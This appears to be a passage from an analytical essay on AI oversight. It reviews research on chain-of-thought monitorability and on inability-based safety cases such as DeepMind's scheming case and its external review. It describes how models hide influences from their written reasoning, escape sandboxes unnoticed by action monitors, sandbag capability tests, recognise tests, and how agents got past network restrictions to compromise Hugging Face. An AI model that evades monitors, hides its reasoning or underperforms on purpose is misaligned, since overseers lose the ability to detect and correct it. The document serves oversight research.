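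In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this argument on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. They asked each model to answer hard classification problems with and without written reasoning. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. They then removed facts from the prompt one at a time to measure how much each influenced the answer, and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged that influence. They ignored facts whose removal changed the chance of the answer by less than 8 percentage points.

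In a difficult medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses for which the model needed its reasoning, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The model almost never acknowledged either influence in its reasoning. Both percentages come from the same formula for R as before.

Their explanation is that a model may need to write out one part of a task but not another. To diagnose a patient, for example, it might need many written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, while the patient's age can affect the decision in a single forward pass without appearing in the text. A fact can also slightly influence the written steps throughout without any sentence being about it. Bürger and colleagues also found failures of this kind.

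These tasks were harmless, and a patient's sex often should affect a diagnosis. But the experiments help show which harms a monitor can be expected to catch. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable when the behaviour takes many consecutive steps of its own, as long as training has not put pressure on the text and the model cannot easily control what it writes. An elaborate plan to break out of a sandbox would probably qualify. An agent could slightly favour one supplier, or give slightly worse advice on one subject, without writing anything suspicious.

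### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March that models were poor at following instructions about what to write in their reasoning, which suggested that they had little control over it. This mattered because a model can evade a monitor by leaving a thought out of its reasoning or making it sound innocent. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

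By September, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by Davies and Bearman, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than its predecessors could, and it has substantially more control over the reasoning it does write. In some tests, its reasoning was also less faithful. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", although such monitoring remains the company's main bet.

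In October Google described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but also found its reasoning legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. Google also reported that Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for the length of the text. This comparison offers limited reassurance because, as Cheng points out, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any other current model. Cheng adds that nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

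Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported slightly more control than in Claude Mythos Preview when testers used the most effective prompt. Anthropic's automated audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. Davies and Bearman regard control as probably necessary for deliberate concealment, but none of these findings shows that a model uses its control to deceive anyone.

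OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes of these changes. Its two indirect measures were how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it controls the one it writes. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, were also better at reasoning without writing. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Developers can't just give up better pretraining, because it is a large part of what makes models useful.

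Architecture is easier to choose. News reports suggested that Astra is a looped model, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. A looped model passes its activations through the same stack of layers several times before it writes each token. Its effective depth is the number of layers multiplied by the number of passes. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small open model, has 48 layers and normally uses them four times, for an effective depth of 192. A deeper model can take more steps between tokens, so it has less need to write out its reasoning.

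In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) increased the number of loops in the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model from four to eight and told it to conceal a hint it had received. Its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science problems and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering problems. The score changed little on five other tasks. Looped models were no less monitorable overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth. These results come from small models, so they don't settle what happened with Astra, but they suggest that the number of loops matters more than whether a model loops.

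### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Most of these figures come from companies describing their own products. The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several developers before release, and it published its own results on 2 December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

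凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for models tested before it was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only what models do when instructed, and gave no figures for how often they do it in normal use.

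In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of the runs. When it did try to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusal rate was about the same in that sandbox, roughly 16% of all runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. A newer model, which the institute identifies only by a code name, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

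The monitor in this result could not read the reasoning, so the result is evidence about monitoring actions alone, which some people hope will be enough once the reasoning stops being informative. That method is also becoming less effective, at least in simple cases.

### How much weight the monitoring can bear

The best argument for keeping this kind of monitoring is that it still catches a lot. According to the 2025 paper that thezvi quotes, monitors that read the reasoning can be far more accurate than those that see only actions. Even at the end of Google's accidental experiment, almost two-thirds of the model's hacks still appeared in its reasoning. OpenAI believes its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents that compromised Hugging Face if it had been running. This is plausible, though it is a company's judgment of its own system after the event. A written plan also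 gives investigators something specific to look into.

No other method is ready to replace monitoring a model's written reasoning. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, concluded that existing oversight methods largely work on today's systems, but that newer ones are not mature enough to compensate if the existing ones fail. It identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and found that some losses could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the properties oversight depends on.

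Developers may also be able to restore some of the monitorability they lose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its own output. This stage uses no monitor or labelled examples of bad behaviour, so it doesn't directly reward the model for fooling a monitor. It improved monitorability in three models with deliberately degraded reasoning, including one trained against a monitor. In models with undamaged reasoning, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. But reasoning can predict an answer well and still omit what influenced it, as in the diagnoses that never mentioned the patient's sex. The method may therefore reveal more about what a model will do than about why.

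The main argument against basing assurance on monitoring is that the absence of alarms is hard to interpret. An alarm gives people a reason to investigate, but when there is none, the model may have planned nothing harmful, planned harm without writing it down, written something misleading, or written a plan that the monitor missed. The first explanation becomes harder to distinguish from the others as models become more capable, which is also when people most need to know which one is true.

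Commercial incentives make this worse. According to TNW (2026), about forty researchers from the leading companies and elsewhere, including Pachocki, asked developers in 2025 to publish measurements of monitorability and to consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Developers now publish some measurements, but OpenAI released Astra after documenting a decline in its monitorability. Davies and Bearman conclude that the risk to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. A company that gave up a more efficient architecture would be at a disadvantage if its competitors did not do the same.

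Davies and Bearman also acknowledge that developers could optimise for whatever measures they have to publish. They therefore specify what developers should report but let them choose the tests, and they expect that improving only one measure would make it visibly inconsistent with the others. But results from different tests cannot be compared. They recommend that independent evaluators with access to the raw reasoning repeat the audit.

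Developers can rely less on the text if, like Google, they directly check a sample of the model's work, including work that raised no alarm. If hacks become more common in that sample while alarms become rarer, the monitoring is failing. This method works for code, where someone can establish whether a solution is genuine, but is much harder to apply to advice or research. A developer who cites a year without alarms in a safety argument would therefore also need evidence that the five conditions held throughout that year for the model and the kind of harm in question.

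## Safety cases built on what a model cannot do

Monitoring starts once a model is running, but its developer has to decide beforehand whether the model is safe to deploy. No test settles that question, so developers ask the narrower question of whether the model fails tests of the abilities that serious harm would require, such as finding security flaws or hiding what it does. This substitution assumes that serious harm does require those abilities and that a model that fails the tests lacks them. The trusted base includes the tests, the software that scores them and the testers' skill at getting the model to do its best.

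The evidence in these safety cases is that testers did not find a capability, which is harder to interpret than a valid signature. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, but also because the testers prompted it poorly or because it did not try.

### The parts of a safety case

Developers have begun to set out this reasoning in safety cases, which engineers already write for nuclear plants and aircraft. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision. All of them assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

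A footbridge can illustrate the parts of a safety case. The claim is that the bridge can safely carry 200 people. The evidence is a test in which engineers loaded it with sandbags that weighed as much as 200 people. The argument gives the reasons why sandbags are a fair substitute for people. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these parts. One defeater is that people's footsteps can make a bridge sway, which a test with sandbags would not show. The case is incomplete until the engineers answer this defeater with another test or narrow the claim to people standing still.

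### An inability argument, step by step

An inability argument is a safety case in which the model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm, even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a template of this kind for cyberattacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the UK AI Security Institute. A developer who follows the template goes through these steps:

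1. The developer states the main claim, that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer describes a risk model, which consists of an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe to run and call for similar skills. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player has to find a hidden string in a practice system.
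4. People with different levels of skill attempt the tasks without the model, which gives the developer thresholds to compare against. The model then attempts them, alone or with a non-expert.
5. If the results stay below the next level of skill, that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the developer concludes that the model does not raise non-experts to that level.

Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the tasks by themselves and apprentices solve 35%. The claim holds if non-experts solve 15% with the model's help, but fails if they solve 40%. The developer needs to test only the easiest risk models, because an AI model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones. This reasoning is less reliable for AI models than for people, because AI models can be good at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones.

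The move from step 2 to step 3 replaces a claim about real attacks with a claim about a set of exercises. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for this move. Testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly, and combined scores may not reflect everything the model could do in a real attack. Step 2 also has a defeater, because a developer may overlook a risk model when some attack methods are secret for national security reasons.

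Developers cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the template relies on them to watch for new kinds of attack after release and respond. But the harm could occur before the developer responds, and a developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights are public. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also objects that this part of the template attaches evidence directly to a claim, with no argument to connect them. The objection has merit, because a plan to watch for new attacks is not evidence that the model poses no risk of them.

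The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* describes the inability argument as one people already make implicitly when they cite capability tests as evidence of safety. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes it explicitly. Google considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of its capability thresholds, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. It plans a written safety case only for models that reach a critical threshold, so the argument that other models are safe has to rely mostly on test results.

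### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case on scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developer's intentions. The main claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had such aims.

The case depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is knowledge of one's own circumstances, such as how one's developer has deployed and restricted one, together with the ability to use that knowledge. The argument has two premises:

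1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of them.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the first by comparing models with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind supported the second with sixteen tests. Five measured stealth, for example whether a model could hide traces of its actions or influence someone's decision without the person noticing. The other eleven measured situational awareness, mostly whether a model would notice a restriction in its surroundings and remove it.

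DeepMind concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm in this way. It expected the conclusion to hold for immediate successors released within four months. It also published reasons the argument could fail, including that a model might act too fast for people to review or might underperform on purpose.

Google used the tests again on Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google called the approach exploratory and set no explicit rule for which results would make the risk unacceptable, so it is hard to know what score would have changed its decision. In April 2026 it added a formal capability level for stealth and situational awareness. Google can still deploy a model that reaches this level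 if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second option relies on a judgment about how the model would behave rather than what it is able to do, which is close to the original question of whether to trust it.

### What the independent reviewers found

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, applied the standards that other industries use for deployment decisions. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it.

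The reviewers credit DeepMind with a clear claim that avoids the harder task of proving that a model's aims are good. They call the tests thoughtful, commend DeepMind for making them public, and note that it is unusually open about the case's possible defeaters. Many of their criticisms concern missing information.

| Part of the case | What the reviewers could not find |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether Google used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research |
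| Main claim | The restriction to harm through scheming, which the rest of the argument assumes |
| Severe harm | A definition; the reviewers used losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties |
| System | Whether "the model" includes its tools, memory and monitors |
| Deployment | Whether "internal" use means DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Engineering records | A log of hazards, targets for reducing risk, and an estimate of the risk that remains |
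| Expiry | Measurable signs that the case no longer holds |

The missing description of the system is one of the more serious gaps. The reviewers outlined a realistic deployment themselves, with eleven components that included the people who assign and review work. DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model. The other components can supply what the model lacks. A prompt may contain information that the model would have to discover for itself in a test, and an agent that keeps notes can learn about its situation over many sessions.

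The reviewers also found little support for the first premise. DeepMind gave no case studies to show that ordinary oversight stops nearly everyone, and the reviewers offered counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. These cases are good evidence that a single harmful change can get past ordinary controls without stealth, but weaker evidence about sabotage, because both were accidents and Knight's loss was less than half of what the reviewers count as severe.

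Barrett and colleagues would also require DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities, because either one might be enough. A model with little stealth, for example, could persuade employees to relax their oversight.

On the second premise, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably do what these tests measure, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests provided much support. In another stealth test, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time, which is weak evidence against DeepMind's conclusion.

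They attribute these gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. Holding the case to aviation standards is somewhat unfair if DeepMind meant it only as research. But Google cited it in the public documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where readers could easily take it as evidence that the model is safe.

### Tests that stand in for real harm

Google's cybersecurity results show how much a safety case depends on the choice of proxy tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in one version of Google's benchmark, but completed none of the 13 in a newer version from start to finish. Someone who saw only one of these results would think the model dangerous or harmless, depending on which one it was. Google concluded that the model had reached its early-warning threshold but not the critical one. That conclusion may well be right, but it required a judgment about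 which tasks resemble real attacks.

In biology, Google acknowledges that tests of models are often highly uncertain proxies for harm, because laboratory work depends on practical skills that written questions don't test. It therefore also considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with either language models or only the internet. Such a trial resembles the real danger much more closely, but it takes longer. The Gemini model in the trial was 2.5 Pro, so Google had to apply the results to a newer model.

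Better proxies do not help when a model can cause harm without the tested abilities. The DeepMind reviewers describe an agent that a researcher has placed in a
badly isolated test environment with too many permissions. It would need technical skill to cause damage, but not necessarily stealth or situational awareness. Something similar happened when OpenAI's agents got past their network restrictions and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

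### Whether the model did its best

A test of ability is useful only if the model performs at full strength. Testers may use poor prompts, provide too few tools or stop too early, and a more patient attacker may then get more out of the same model. Google tries to give models suitable tools and computing time, but notes that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities. Updates add uncertainty because the tested version may not be the one released. Outside testers examined an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google judged that the final version was not materially more capable. An attested benchmark could prove which version was tested, but not that the test measured its full ability.

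A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To guard against this, testers can train the model on examples of the task done well. If the model has been hiding an ability, its scores should then rise sharply. Goemans and colleagues caution that this can fail if the examples suit the model badly, and that a government with better examples might draw out more of the ability than the testers did. According to the DeepMind reviewers, DeepMind took no such precaution. This makes its argument partly circular, because a model with good situational awareness would be best able to recognise a test of situational awareness and fail it deliberately.

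There is some evidence that models recognise tests. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour. Models that correctly recognised a scenario as a test typically acted more safely, but sometimes the recognition led them to misbehave. The measured rates could therefore be wrong in either direction, though they are more likely to be too low. This research measured models' tendencies rather than their abilities, but a model needs the same kind of recognition to fail an ability test on purpose.

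If a model can fail a test deliberately, its failure is weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. A model without it fails the test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 10% of the time when trying its best. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to (0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95), or 2.6%. But if a model with the ability has a 50% chance of recognising the test and failing deliberately, it fails 55% of the time, and the chance drops only to 12.6%.

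Nobody knows how often models fail deliberately. Models can also fail without intending to deceive, for instance by refusing tasks that look like security tests, as Claude Fable 5 may have done in the multi-agent experiments on CaMeL. Testers who count a refusal as a failure would underestimate the model's ability. A model's written reasoning may show that it recognised a test, but this evidence is becoming less reliable too.

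### How soon a result expires

Developers who rely on such a safety case also keep improving their models, and some of the improvements directly undermine it. Barrett and colleagues point out that useful agents need to plan well and understand their surroundings, but DeepMind's case requires them to lack those abilities.

Google sets alert thresholds below its critical ones, so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think later reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For a while Google could not rule out that Deep Think had also reached the critical threshold, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Such uncertainty is typical near a threshold. The AI Security Institute advises placing less confidence in an inability argument as scores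 approach the limit, because small errors in the tests or the limit then matter more.

In the institute's sandbox tests, a recent model escaped unnoticed far more often than earlier ones, which suggests that safety cases based on models' poor stealth may not hold much longer. Those tests were not DeepMind's, so they don't refute the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a developer could hardly reuse that case for a current model without running new tests.

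### How doubts combine

Most safety cases depend on several claims that must all be true. Five independent claims that each have a 95% chance of being true have a 77% chance of all being true (0.95⁵). In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did the reverse calculation for a small, seven-component part of the cyber template. To be 95% confident in that part, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They doubted that anyone could justify such confidence in claims about future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven components.

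The independence assumption is often wrong, because one error can affect several claims. This has a limited effect on the result when all the claims must be true. If five claims are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true ranges from 75%, if no two are ever false together, to 95%, if they are always false together.

Shared errors weaken a safety case much more when one piece of evidence serves as a backup for another. DeepMind's second premise has this structure because the model only has to lack one of two abilities, stealth or situational awareness. Suppose the tests for each ability have a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that both sets mislead is 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. But a model that deliberately failed tests would probably fail both sets. If this shared cause accounts for half of each 20%, the chance that both mislead is 0.10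 + 0.90 × 0.111², or about 11%. If it accounts for all of each 20%, the chance is 20%, and the second set of tests adds no protection.

More testing would not easily remove the remaining doubt. The DeepMind reviewers note that other industries typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure, all representative of real use.

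### Safety cases as paperwork

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have borrowed the name "safety case" without most of the practice behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers list the hazards, remove those they can and reduce the rest, and a named person or organisation accepts the remaining risk. These industries also test their systems, but aircraft are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development. AI safety cases mostly start after training and report that tests found no serious problem.

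For a language model, a fuller safety case could explain what the developer removed from the training data, or why the developer chose an architecture that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from other industries will not transfer to systems this unpredictable. Their proposal would give reviewers more kinds of evidence, but it would not fix weak tests.

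They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms what its writers already believe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*, found that the aircraft had serious design flaws and that its recent safety case had been the best opportunity to catch them. But the people responsible for the safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades, and they treated the work as a documentation exercise that left many hazards unresolved.

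An AI developer who already expects a model to be harmless could easily do the same, and language models let people produce the documents with much less work. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that AI-written safety cases may look coherent when nobody understands them. They propose that decision-makers demonstrate their understanding, for example by predicting how the system would behave and challenging the argument. They designed such tests for a fictional robotics company that wants to use a coding agent, but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

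### Who checks the argument

An independent reviewer can catch some of this, but only with enough access. The DeepMind reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents and spent much of their time reconstructing information that Google may already have had. They recommend that trusted reviewers be able to run tests themselves and read the logs.

Some evaluators now have access of this kind. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff at the evaluator METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an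 agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Some redaction is reasonable because companies have legitimate secrets, but if a redacted passage contains a defeater, readers may think the argument is stronger than it is. The DeepMind reviewers suggest that developers at least disclose that they have withheld evidence and explain its role in the argument. Delays can matter just as much. If a conclusion is valid for four months, a review published three months late is of little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model.

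Evaluators with voluntary access also depend on the company's continued goodwill. Illinois, however, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers covered by its law from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). No other US state had passed such a requirement. An annual audit can establish whether a developer follows its own procedures, but the developer may release several models between audits.

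Companies that build products on these models have even less evidence to work from. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that these companies would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which they could use in their own safety cases, but that developers do not currently provide one.

### The value of an explicit argument

Critics worry that safety cases create false confidence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

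Defenders also reply that developers already rely on the inability argument whenever they release a model because it did badly on dangerous tasks. Writing the argument down makes its weak points easier to find without making it weaker. The DeepMind review supports them, because six outsiders with little help from the company could identify the claim about employee oversight, look for counterexamples and explain which conclusions depended on it. They could not have done this with a table of test scores. However, DeepMind had itself identified several of the same weaknesses and left them unresolved, so exposing a weak point does not guarantee that anyone will fix it.

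The AI Security Institute expects developers of more capable models to need other arguments, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse. Those arguments will usually still include a claim that the model cannot do something. For example, a developer who relies on filters to stop criminals from misusing a model also has to show that the model could not intentionally cause the harm by itself.
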